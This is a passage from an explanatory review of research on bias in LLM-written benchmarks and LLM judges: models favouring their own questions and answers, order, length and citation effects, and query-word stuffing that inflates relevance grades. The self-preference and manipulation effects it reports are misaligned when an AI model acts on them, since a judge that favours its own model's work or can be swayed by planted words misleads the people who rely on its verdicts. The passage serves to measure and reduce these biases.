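| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
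| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Claude, the calculation is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550. Each model ranks itself first when results are averaged over the four languages, and both of Claude's peers rank it last. The pattern also holds within each language, except for Gemini on Kurdish, where its self-bias is 0.005.

The baseline is the other models' rankings rather than human judgement, and those models are biased too. Suppose three models translate equally well, and one of them ranks all three fairly, giving each an average rank of 2. If the other two always put themselves first, they will each give the fair model an average rank of 2.5, and it will appear to have a self-bias of −0.5 although it hasn't favoured itself. Some of the bias in the table may therefore come from the other models' tests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures relative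 preference and leave large-scale human evaluation to future work.

To measure how much self-bias comes from question writing alone, the researchers replaced the LLM judges with MetricX-QE, a separate program that estimates translation quality. They also had the models judge translations of human-written texts.

| Model | Writes only | Judges only | Writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
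| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |

All three models favour themselves more when they both write and judge than when they only write. The change is largest for Claude, whose score goes from −0.093 to −0.550 (more negative means more self-bias). Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's figures show the effects of the two roles adding up. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced more self-bias than both roles together. The judging-only figures come from different texts, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

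Google developed both Gemini and MetricX, but a constant bias in MetricX toward Gemini's translations would affect all three models' tests equally and cancel out when one rank is subtracted from another.

### How repetitive text helps its author

Xu and colleagues told the models to vary the topic, length and style of their texts, but each model's texts still resembled one another. They measured this by comparing each text with the five most similar texts from each model, using chrF, which scores the overlap between two texts' character sequences. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against its own other texts, compared with about 32 against those by Gemini or Claude. All three models also used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. When a model knows little of a language, it seems to reuse its own small set of phrases, which it may then translate more easily and may rate more highly as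 a judge.

In extreme cases, a model got stuck repeating a phrase. This happened in 22.3% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats the word for "activities" dozens of times. Gemini translated it as a normal sentence that ends with "various other activities". Another model that reproduced the repetition would produce a worse translation and score lower.

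This self-repair can explain only a small part of the bias. Going by the published percentages, Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 77 of the 89 repetitive texts Gemini wrote, while GPT-4.1's kept it in 81 and Claude's in 84. GPT-4.1 wrote only 23 such texts and showed no consistent advantage on them. Claude wrote none, yet it had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and judged.

Models can also avoid material they would find hard to translate. In the main experiment, the writer produced an English reference translation along with each text. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without a reference, the average MetricX error score of the translations rose from 2.73 to 8.49, which suggests that Gemini had been choosing texts it could translate. The increases were smaller for the other models. Self-bias remained without the references, reaching −0.763 for Claude on Bemba.

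Self-bias largely disappeared when the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara. It ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. The models' English texts were varied to a similar degree, so no model had distinctive writing habits to benefit from.

To see whether this extends beyond translation, Xu and colleagues had the three models write open-ended prompts, answer them and judge the answers. The task imitates Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots' replies, but no people voted in this test. Gemini and Claude favoured themselves less in English, a widely spoken language, than in Bemba. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba, and Claude's was 0.005 and −0.180. GPT-4.1 favoured itself about equally in English (−0.205), Korean (−0.208) and Bemba (−0.218).

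High scores can also hide self-bias. In a Chinese-to-English test, every model averaged above 5.5 out of 6, so there was little room for a judge to raise its own score. For less capable models, the choice of test maker mattered less. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three open models in the same order on translation from Bemba, because the three differed greatly in quality.

### Changing the questions and keys

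Yuan and colleagues combined several remedies into one method, also called SILENCER. The table shows self-bias (B) and the correlation (r) between models' scores on the generated test and on the human benchmark. The starting bias in mathematics is higher than the 0.103 reported above because the reference models in these experiments came from a larger group of 16.

| Remedy | Mathematics: B | r | Language understanding: B | r |
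|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1205 | 0.79 | 0.0802 | 0.68 |
| Shared attributes | 0.1179 | 0.79 | 0.0748 | 0.69 |
| Cross-paraphrasing | 0.1074 | 0.80 | 0.0759 | 0.68 |
| Label calibration | 0.1109 | 0.83 | 0.0583 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.1002 | 0.84 | 0.0517 | 0.71 |
| All three, with tests pooled | 0.0218 | 0.92 | 0.0076 | 0.80 |
| All three, with a weighted pool | 0.0140 | 0.94 | 0.0011 | 0.83 |

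Sharing attributes is meant to reduce the bias that comes from each writer's choice of subject. Each writer lists attributes for BenchMaker, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, then sees the other writers' lists and merges the best entries into its own. This barely reduces self-bias, perhaps because the writer still decides which attributes to keep and how to turn them into questions.

Cross-paraphrasing addresses style by having a randomly chosen writer reword each question without changing its meaning. With three writers, about a third of the questions are reworded by their own author. Rewording also leaves the subject and answer key unchanged. In mathematics, this step reduced self-bias more than correcting the keys did, although wrong keys had appeared to be the largest source of the bias. This mismatch is another reason to treat the percentages for the three sources as rough.

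In label calibration, all the writers answer each question, and the original writer reads their reasoning before deciding on the answer key. It can still keep a wrong answer, and this step won't catch a mistake that all the writers share. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the keys correct before calibration and 89.2% after, so by its count more than one in ten were still wrong. Together, the three steps removed about a sixth of the self-bias in mathematics and just over a third in language understanding.

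### Pooling several writers

Most of the improvement comes from combining tests written by different models. Each model then has an advantage on its own questions and a disadvantage on the rest, and the two partly cancel out. Combining tests reduced self-bias in mathematics from 0.1002 to 0.0218 without increasing the number of questions.

The average self-bias is low partly because of how it is calculated. If the models that wrote the questions were also the whole reference group, their relative performances would average 1 on both the pooled test and the human test, so their average self-bias would be zero even if the pooled test strongly favoured some of them. The reference group here was larger, so a low average wasn't guaranteed, but the rise in correlation with the human benchmark from 0.84 to 0.92 is better evidence that the test improved.

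Adding writers reduces self-bias more than adding questions. With simple pooling, going from three writers to seven reduced it from 0.031 to 0.008, while making the test four times as long left it at 0.021.

SILENCER also weights the writers' tests, without using human labels. It starts with equal weights and computes each model's average score over all the tests. It then measures how strongly the scores on each test correlate with these averages, gives more weight to the tests with stronger correlations, and repeats this until the weights stop changing. The final test takes more questions from the writers with higher weights.

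The gain over simple pooling is modest. With only three writers, the correlation with the human benchmark rises from 0.909 to 0.912. The weights also depend on consensus, so if most writers share a bias, the method will give less weight to a test that lacks it.

Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, the full method raised the average correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 and reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more tokens. These human benchmarks include the two that some models may have seen in training, so a perfect correlation would not be ideal.

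### Filtering, exclusion and templates

Pooling needs several models that write well in the same language, and there may not be several for a language like Bemba. In preliminary trials, Xu and colleagues found that open models could not write good enough texts in such languages. They tried diversity filtering instead, in which a model writes four times as many texts as needed and only those least like its other texts are kept. The table compares self-bias on the most varied quarter of each model's Bemba and Aymara texts with self-bias on a random quarter.

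| Model | Writes only: random | Writes only: varied | Writes and judges: random | Writes and judges: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.207 | −0.170 | −0.342 | −0.250 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.240 | −0.195 | −0.256 | −0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.053 | 0.045 | −0.616 | −0.600 |

When the model that wrote the texts also judges the translations, filtering for varied texts removes little of the bias compared with using a random set. The filter changes only the texts, so the judge can still recognise and prefer its own translations. Xu and colleagues emphasise the larger difference between the most varied and the most repetitive texts, but a test maker who doesn't filter would use something like the random set.

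Another option is to exclude each model's own questions from its score, as Hong and colleagues do. This removes the direct advantage but gives each model a slightly different test. Claude's questions were easy, so excluding them lowers Claude's score relative to the other models, which still get credit for answering them. That may be partly why Claude came last, with 59.7%. To compare two models fairly, a test maker could use only the questions that neither wrote. Even then, a model might benefit from questions written by a closely related model that makes the same mistakes.

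Templates restrict the writer more tightly. For *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about people's movements in first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in fixed question templates. Set rules produced the correct answers and wrong options from human annotations, so Gemini had little control over style or subject and none over the answer key. But such a test can cover only what its templates and annotations allow. A library could use this method for questions about loan periods and fines, but a template for a student who doesn't know that interlibrary loan exists would be much harder to write.

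## How wording, length and order sway LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade unfairly even when the questions are sound and the answer key is correct. Suppose two library assistants both say that a borrower has seven days to return a recalled book, but one adds a heading and the words "Source: Lending Rules". A judge asked which answer is more accurate should declare a tie. If it picks the answer with the source line, or whichever answer comes first in the prompt, it is responding to something other than accuracy.

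Researchers measure these effects by changing one feature of the answers or the prompt, keeping the quality the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. This separates bias from lack of knowledge, because a judge that lacks knowledge of the lending rules may wrongly accept "ten days", but will probably do so however the answer is formatted.

### A benchmark of twelve biases

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method to build the benchmark JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. For seven of the 12 biases, an LLM rewrote each pair to add a tempting feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. In one illustration, the better answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the worse one cites an invented "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" to claim the opposite.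 Other tests leave the answers unchanged and alter the prompt, for example by adding that 90% of people prefer the worse answer.

The table shows the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. In the order test, the better answer moves from first place to second.

| Judge | Length | False authority | Formatting | Majority opinion | Order | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
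| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |

The stronger models are less biased overall, but each is still vulnerable to some biases. Models trained specifically to write judgments did worse than most general-purpose models, with overall rates from 23.9% to 42.4%.

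These rates include some noise, because a judge may change its verdict after any rewrite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong but also 291 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias. The benchmark may also be too easy. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer, which probably removed some pairs that would mislead a strong judge.

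Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs. They found that 95 had the intended feature and that the better answer was still better in 97. Formatting was the weakest case, since 2 of its 16 rewrites changed which answer was better. The students could see which answer the original raters had preferred, which may have made them more likely to agree with that preference.

### Order

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges could favour an answer for its place in the prompt. In early studies, swapping two answers reversed 25% to 50% of verdicts, according to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 newer judges on the questions and human votes that Zheng and colleagues had collected (MT-Bench), showing each pair in both orders. Their measure of order bias is

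|P(first answer wins) − 0.5|,

which is 0 if the first answer wins half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 and GPT-5.4 0.083. The worst was Qwen3-8B at 0.192.

Rerunning the same prompt does not reveal position bias. Qwen3-8B was among the most consistent judges when repeatedly given the same pair in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992, because it kept favouring the same position.

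A low bias score can also hide many reversals. If a judge picks whichever answer is shown first for 20 pairs and whichever is shown second for another 20, the two tendencies cancel out and the score is 0. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no net bias on MT-Bench, but *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers that contain advertising, reports that swapping the order changed about 30% of Claude's verdicts and about 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These percentages are averages over six rating dimensions and include changes from a win to a tie as well as full reversals. The answers in the advertising pairs may also be harder to tell apart than those in MT-Bench.

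The direction of the bias varies too, even for one model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of news summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times for 273 pairs, and whichever came first both times for 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slight bias on MT-Bench (0.041), but in *BayesJudge* it chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one. A team therefore has to measure order bias on its own task and with its own prompt.

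### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of calls and turns some real differences into ties.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured how often this happens with four small open models, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections, which human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. Each pair contained one passage from a higher category of relevance than the other, and the model had to choose between them. The results for 2019 were:

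| Judge | Right in both orders | Reversed | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% |

The published reversal rates for both years range from 24% to 45%. The 24% is probably a misprint for 30%, because the three figures for that model otherwise add up to only 94%. Reversals were most common when both passages were relevant, but the judges also reversed nearly a third of their decisions between one of the best passages and an irrelevant one.

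When the two verdicts agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that these judges rarely prefer the worse passage outright and more often fail to distinguish the two. The paper counts the reversals as cases where the judge overrated the worse passage, but a judge that underrated the better one would produce the same result.

In a reversed pair, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Based on the table, Qwen3-8B would therefore be right on about 50.6 + 45.4 / 2 = 73.3% of pairs and wrong on 26.7% if it judged each pair once, in a random order. Judging each pair in both orders cuts the wrong verdicts to 4.0%, but it also cuts the right ones to 50.6% and leaves the rest as ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the better passages score 73.3% either way. Random order is therefore enough for comparing average scores over a large test, and it needs half as many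 judgments. Judging in both orders is more useful when someone will act on individual verdicts.

Yu and colleagues also found that the models' confidence, measured by the probability they gave to their answer, could not identify the unreliable verdicts. Average confidence was between 0.97 and 0.99 for correct choices and between 0.95 and 0.98 for incorrect ones. In about three quarters of the reversed pairs, the model was more than 95% confident in both of its contradictory verdicts.

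### Length

Length is harder to isolate than order because extra words usually add meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning. Their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46 pairs, at least two of the three annotators thought one version claimed more than the other. Filtering for such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about the longer sentences so often that the researchers dropped those sentences from the experiment.

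Studies of judges' length bias disagree widely. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias no longer needs much attention under standard pairwise prompts. But Qwen3-8B, whose correlation in that study was 0.001, reversed 41.2% of its correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench when the worse answer was made longer and the better one shorter.

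The near-zero correlations are also surprising. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matches 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The judges agreed with about 79% to 85% of those votes when ties are left out. If length helps predict the votes, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with it. The calculation method may therefore have hidden a relationship, and direct edits are better evidence. They suggest that length still affects some judges, though JudgeBiasBench doesn't include the 2026 models that Norman and colleagues tested.

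Yu and colleagues tested how passage length affects the relevance grades that LLM judges give. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and lengthen passages, then check that its own rewrites had kept the meaning. All four judges tended to give the shortened passages lower grades. Lengthening raised low grades and sometimes reduced high ones. The lengthening result is weak evidence, because grades at either end of the scale can only move toward the middle. Changing sentences between active and passive voice made no systematic difference.

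One way to reduce length bias is to adjust the scores after judging. In 2024, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge to rank models. The new version estimates how verdicts depend on the difference in length and predicts what they would be if both answers were equally long. This needs no extra judging, but it can also remove credit that a longer answer earned by including more of what the user needs.

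Another remedy is to control length when choosing the test pairs. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing judges, was meant to keep the better answer from being the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that the better answer instead tended to be the shorter one, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench avoids most of this problem by presenting every answer in three styles, and Chen and colleagues' surface predictor scored only 54.7% on it.

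### Citations and strict instructions

Newer models can still be swayed by presentation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*) copied answers to questions that require combining facts, then added source titles, citation marks and similar labels to the copies. The content was unchanged, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the labelled copy 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not fully explain the effect, and source labels alone had one of the strongest effects.

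The bias toward citations had little effect when one answer was clearly better. The researchers made 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer every time. Citations therefore seem to sway judges mainly when the answers are otherwise about equally good. That can still distort a ranking of similar systems, because an assistant that displays sources could win most of the comparisons that should be ties.

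An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations. Zhao and colleagues tried increasingly strict instructions, and the strictest eliminated wins for worse answers with citations. But the judges also stopped noticing missing steps:

| Judge | Complete answer chosen, ordinary prompt | Complete answer chosen, strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11% |

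Almost all the other verdicts were ties. The strictest prompt was deliberately extreme, but just telling judges to put correctness first reduced Claude's rate to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79.0%. The judges still recognised plainly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy, so a check that used only right and wrong answers would not have revealed the drop.

Splitting the task into two calls worked better. The first converts each answer into a standard record of its claims, reasoning and missing support, without the citation display, and the second compares the records. This brought the rate for the three judges back to 97–100%, but cost five to six times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Because the record has a field for missing support, the first call already does part of the judging.

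Retraining the judge is another option. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse answer had a misleading feature. The model then reversed 10.8% of correct verdicts, down from 26.9%. Similar training without those pairs reduced the share to 20.7%. Training with the misleading pairs also lowered accuracy by up to four points on four general tests of judging.

The judge may also have learned to penalise the features instead of ignoring them. After training, it was more accurate on pairs with a misleading feature (77.4%) than on the original pairs (72.1%). In the training data, the feature usually appeared in the worse answer, so the judge could often pick the better answer by rejecting the one with the feature. It could then underrate a good answer that is confident or well formatted.

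### Order within a rubric

Scoring answers one at a time with a rubric avoids comparing them in a particular order, but the rubric also lists its scores in an order. A prompt may list the scores from 1 to 5 with a description of each, which makes scoring similar to answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged these lists so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time.

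When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Rearranging the scores changed which answer ranked highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affected the results.

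Averaging over several random arrangements reduces the bias. For the judges that benefited, three arrangements gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did, and five gave about 85%. Using three to five arrangements takes three to five times as many calls as using one. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for the most biased judges, so it makes sense to measure a judge's bias before making the extra calls. The study covers six open models and none of the leading commercial ones.

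### Inflated relevance labels

LLM judges can also overrate relevance, giving passages higher grades than human assessors do. Yu and colleagues had four models grade single passages from 0 to 3. The models' grades were higher than the human ones for 45% to 67% of the passages and lower for 5% to 12%. On average, they were between half a grade and almost a full grade higher. The models seldom gave an irrelevant passage a 3, but often gave it a 1 or 2.

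Some of this imbalance would appear even if the judges had no tendency to grade too high, because a judge cannot underrate a passage that people graded 0. Suppose people graded half the passages 0 and the rest were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. A judge that picked grades at random would overrate 50% of the passages and underrate 25%, a ratio of two to one. The ratio for the four models is at least four to one, so they do seem to grade too high.

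Using only two labels, relevant and irrelevant, worked better. The share of labels that were too high fell to between 19% and 45%, and Cohen's kappa with the human labels rose from 0.09–0.24 to 0.16–0.42. However, such labels cannot distinguish a perfect passage from an adequate one. Confidence was again of little use, since it was about as high for passages the models wrongly called relevant as for those they labelled correctly.

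Larger models did better even in 2024. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of nine models on later TREC collections, where human assessors had marked 33% of the passages relevant. Command-R+ marked 70% to 84% relevant, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o marked 32% to 41%. Asking GPT-4 to explain its label lengthened its output and reduced the share it marked relevant from 53% to 31%, but the same request slightly raised GPT-4o's share. Individual labels can still be wrong when the total is realistic: with the shortest prompt, GPT-4o marked almost the same number of passages relevant as the assessors did, but they had rejected 31% of the passages it marked relevant.

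### Query words without an answer

Alaofi and colleagues noticed that the passages LLM judges wrongly marked relevant often contained many of the query's words. When they inserted those words into random or irrelevant passages, many of the models marked the passages relevant. This result alone does not show whether a judge reacts to the words themselves or to the meaning they suggest.

Yu and colleagues separated the two by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the judge had called irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

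| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Meaning only | Says that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives |
| Words only | Says that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping |
| Query only | "do goldfish grow" |

The first sentence answers the question in different words. The other two use the question's words without answering it, so the passage should still get a 0.

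When a sentence in the passage answered the query without using its words, most judges gave the passage a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that judges undervalue such answers. But the TREC scale allows a 2 when an answer is hidden among other material, as it is here, so a 2 may be correct.

The other versions are clearer evidence of bias. Adding the words-only sentence raised many grades. Gemma graded these passages about as high as those that contained an answer, while Qwen still gave most of them 0. Adding just the query often produced the top grade, which Gemma gave to most of the passages. Mistral and Qwen were less affected. A website could exploit this bias by repeating likely queries on its pages. Even if no website does this, the bias could favour search systems that match words over those that find the same information in different wording.

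Neither study tested a leading model from 2026, so the size of this effect in current judges is uncertain. The difference between Gemma and Qwen suggests that the effect varies a lot even among small models.

### Verdicts that miss real differences

A judge that gave every answer the same grade would pass all these tests for bias, because its grades would never change. Chen and colleagues therefore measured both how often verdicts change when they should and how often they stay the same when they should.

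The researchers gave LLM judges scientific claims with their evidence and asked whether each claim went further than its evidence. They made some harmless edits to the claims, such as changing the format or word order, and other edits that made the claims too strong. For example, "the method may improve performance in this basin" can become a claim about all basins, or a claim that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Three annotators labelled the edits without knowing their purpose, and the researchers kept those where the majority label matched the intended effect.

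Seven judges scored the sentences, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed for only 31.9% of the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most real changes (56.1%) and Llama 4 Scout the fewest (9.3%). The judges detected edits that widened a claim (38.3%) more often than edits that made it more confident (26.2%). They most often missed the removal of a cautious word such as "may".

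The low detection rate depends partly on the cut-off. A looser one would catch more real changes but also more harmless ones. The judges were also mostly small or inexpensive models. Still, people could see these differences, and the judges missed most of them while appearing very stable. Strict instructions had a similar effect on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, which stopped favouring citations but also stopped detecting missing steps. A team checking a remedy for bias therefore needs pairs in which one answer is slightly better, as well as pairs that should tie.

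## Judges that favour their own model or its family

Suppose the library's judge runs on the same model as one of the assistants and prefers that assistant's answer in 70% of comparisons. The judge may be biased, or the assistant may really give the better answer 70% of the time, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone. Judge self-preference means favouring answers from the judge's own model more than their quality warrants, and family preference means doing the same for other models in its family. Unlike writer self-bias, both can distort a test even when people wrote the questions and answer key. Measuring them requires some estimate of the answers' quality.

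### The same answer before different judges

One way to deal with this is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight models 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. Every answer therefore has one rank from its own model and seven from outside judges. For one answer, Answer Rank Bias is

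D = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ rₖ − r(own),

where J is the number of judges, rₖ is the rank from outside judge k, and the sum runs over the outside judges. Rank 1 is the best. If the outside judges put an answer fifth on average and its own model puts it second, D is 3. Both terms concern the same answer, so a model doesn't get a positive value just for writing well.

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than outside judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges had a positive bias:

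| Model | Average rank from all judges | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
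| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

The win rates in the third column are a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put itself first, but the other judges usually put it first too. The Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers highly, yet placed them higher than the other judges did.

Answer Rank Bias has a ceiling that depends on how highly outside judges rank a model's answers, because no answer can rank above first. The published figures imply that outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have exceeded about 1.0. Its score of 0.97 is therefore no evidence that it judges more fairly than the GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias could be larger because the other judges ranked its answers at about 4.7 on average, and it ranked them at about 1.7.

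As in the earlier translation experiment, the outside judges also favour themselves, so a judge with no self-preference would still score about 0.15 here. This baseline makes little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but it is about half of Qwen 3.8 27B's.

When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on 200 of the questions. Hiding names is therefore not much of a safeguard, because the judges respond to something in the answers themselves. Removing the five scoring criteria from the prompt left the average bias at 1.26 on a sample of 100. In 200 simulated consultations with a patient, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

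The judges' scores don't show the same pattern as their ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above almost all the others, but scored them 0.75 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5, than outside judges did. Terra probably marks strictly in general. Raw scores reflect a judge's strictness as well as its bias, whereas ranks depend only on how the judge orders the same eight answers.

Judges also seem to favour their sibling, the other model from the same company. They placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say this figure does not isolate family preference, because it includes each judge's verdict on its own answer. But if judges favoured only their own answers, averaging in the sibling's answers would reduce the figure to about 0.6. Together, the two published averages imply that judges placed their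 sibling's answers about 1.15 positions higher than judges from other families did, and their own about 1.4 positions higher. Most of the self-preference in this experiment therefore extends to the family.

The design cannot show which judge is right. A model may have its own standard for a good medical answer and apply it both when writing and when judging, without recognising its own work. That standard could even be better than the others'. A physicians' review that might settle this is not yet complete.

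### Equally wrong answers

Another approach uses questions on which the judge's own model gave the worse answer, so that any vote for it is a mistake. But the mistake may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Suppose a question asks about a lending period, and the judge prefers its own model's "ten days" to the correct "seven days" 40% of the time. If it also prefers another model's "fourteen days" to the correct answer 38% of the time, most of its mistakes come from failing to recognise the correct lending period. Only the remaining 2 percentage points could be self-preference.

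Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this comparison to four earlier studies of self-preference. For each question where the judge's answer had lost to a reference answer, they found other models' answers that had lost to the same reference. They subtracted the judge's support for those answers from its support for its own answer.

The results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In 28 of them (52%), the judge still supported its own losing answers significantly more than other models' losing answers. In 21, the difference was zero or negative. Subtracting the baseline reduced the judges' measured support for their own losing answers by 89.6% on average, or by 93.5% with two sets of news summaries included.

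Those two percentages understate the remaining bias. They include cases where the difference became negative, which count as reductions of more than 100%. They are also measured against all the mistaken votes, whatever caused them. In the 28 significant cases, the remaining preference ranged from 1 to 23 percentage points, with a median of 9. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% support and other models' wrong answers 42.1%. Subtracting the second figure, the baseline, removes nearly two thirds of the first, but the remaining 23 points are still a strong preference.

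The preference was significant in all 6 tests on translation and truthfulness but in only 2 of 11 tests on mathematics. The mathematics tests had 20 to 144 wrong answers per judge, so they could easily have missed a small preference.

Two answers can lose to the same reference without being equally bad. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' losing summaries, perhaps because the other models' summaries were better. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models of similar ability, and again using only answers that made the same mistake. Both results agreed with the main analysis but were less precise.

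### Gold judges and model size

One of the four earlier studies estimates quality with a panel of other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 compare the same answers as the judge and averaged their verdicts into a "gold" judgment. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = (win rate the judge gives its own model) − (win rate the gold judges give that model).

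Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own answers by the gold judges' standard. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Without the subtraction, Qwen would appear to favour itself slightly, because Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%.

Chen and colleagues checked the gold judges against people on 100 pairs of answers. The win rates were close, at 66% from the gold judges and 63% from people, but the two agreed on only 74 pairs. A DBG score of two or three points is therefore within the gold judges' error.

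The score also counts guessing as self-preference. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes against Llama-3.1-70B and concluded that larger judges are less biased. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7%, compared with 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the published answers with their own baseline and found the opposite pattern:

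| Qwen2.5 judge | Support for its own losing answers | Support for other models' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
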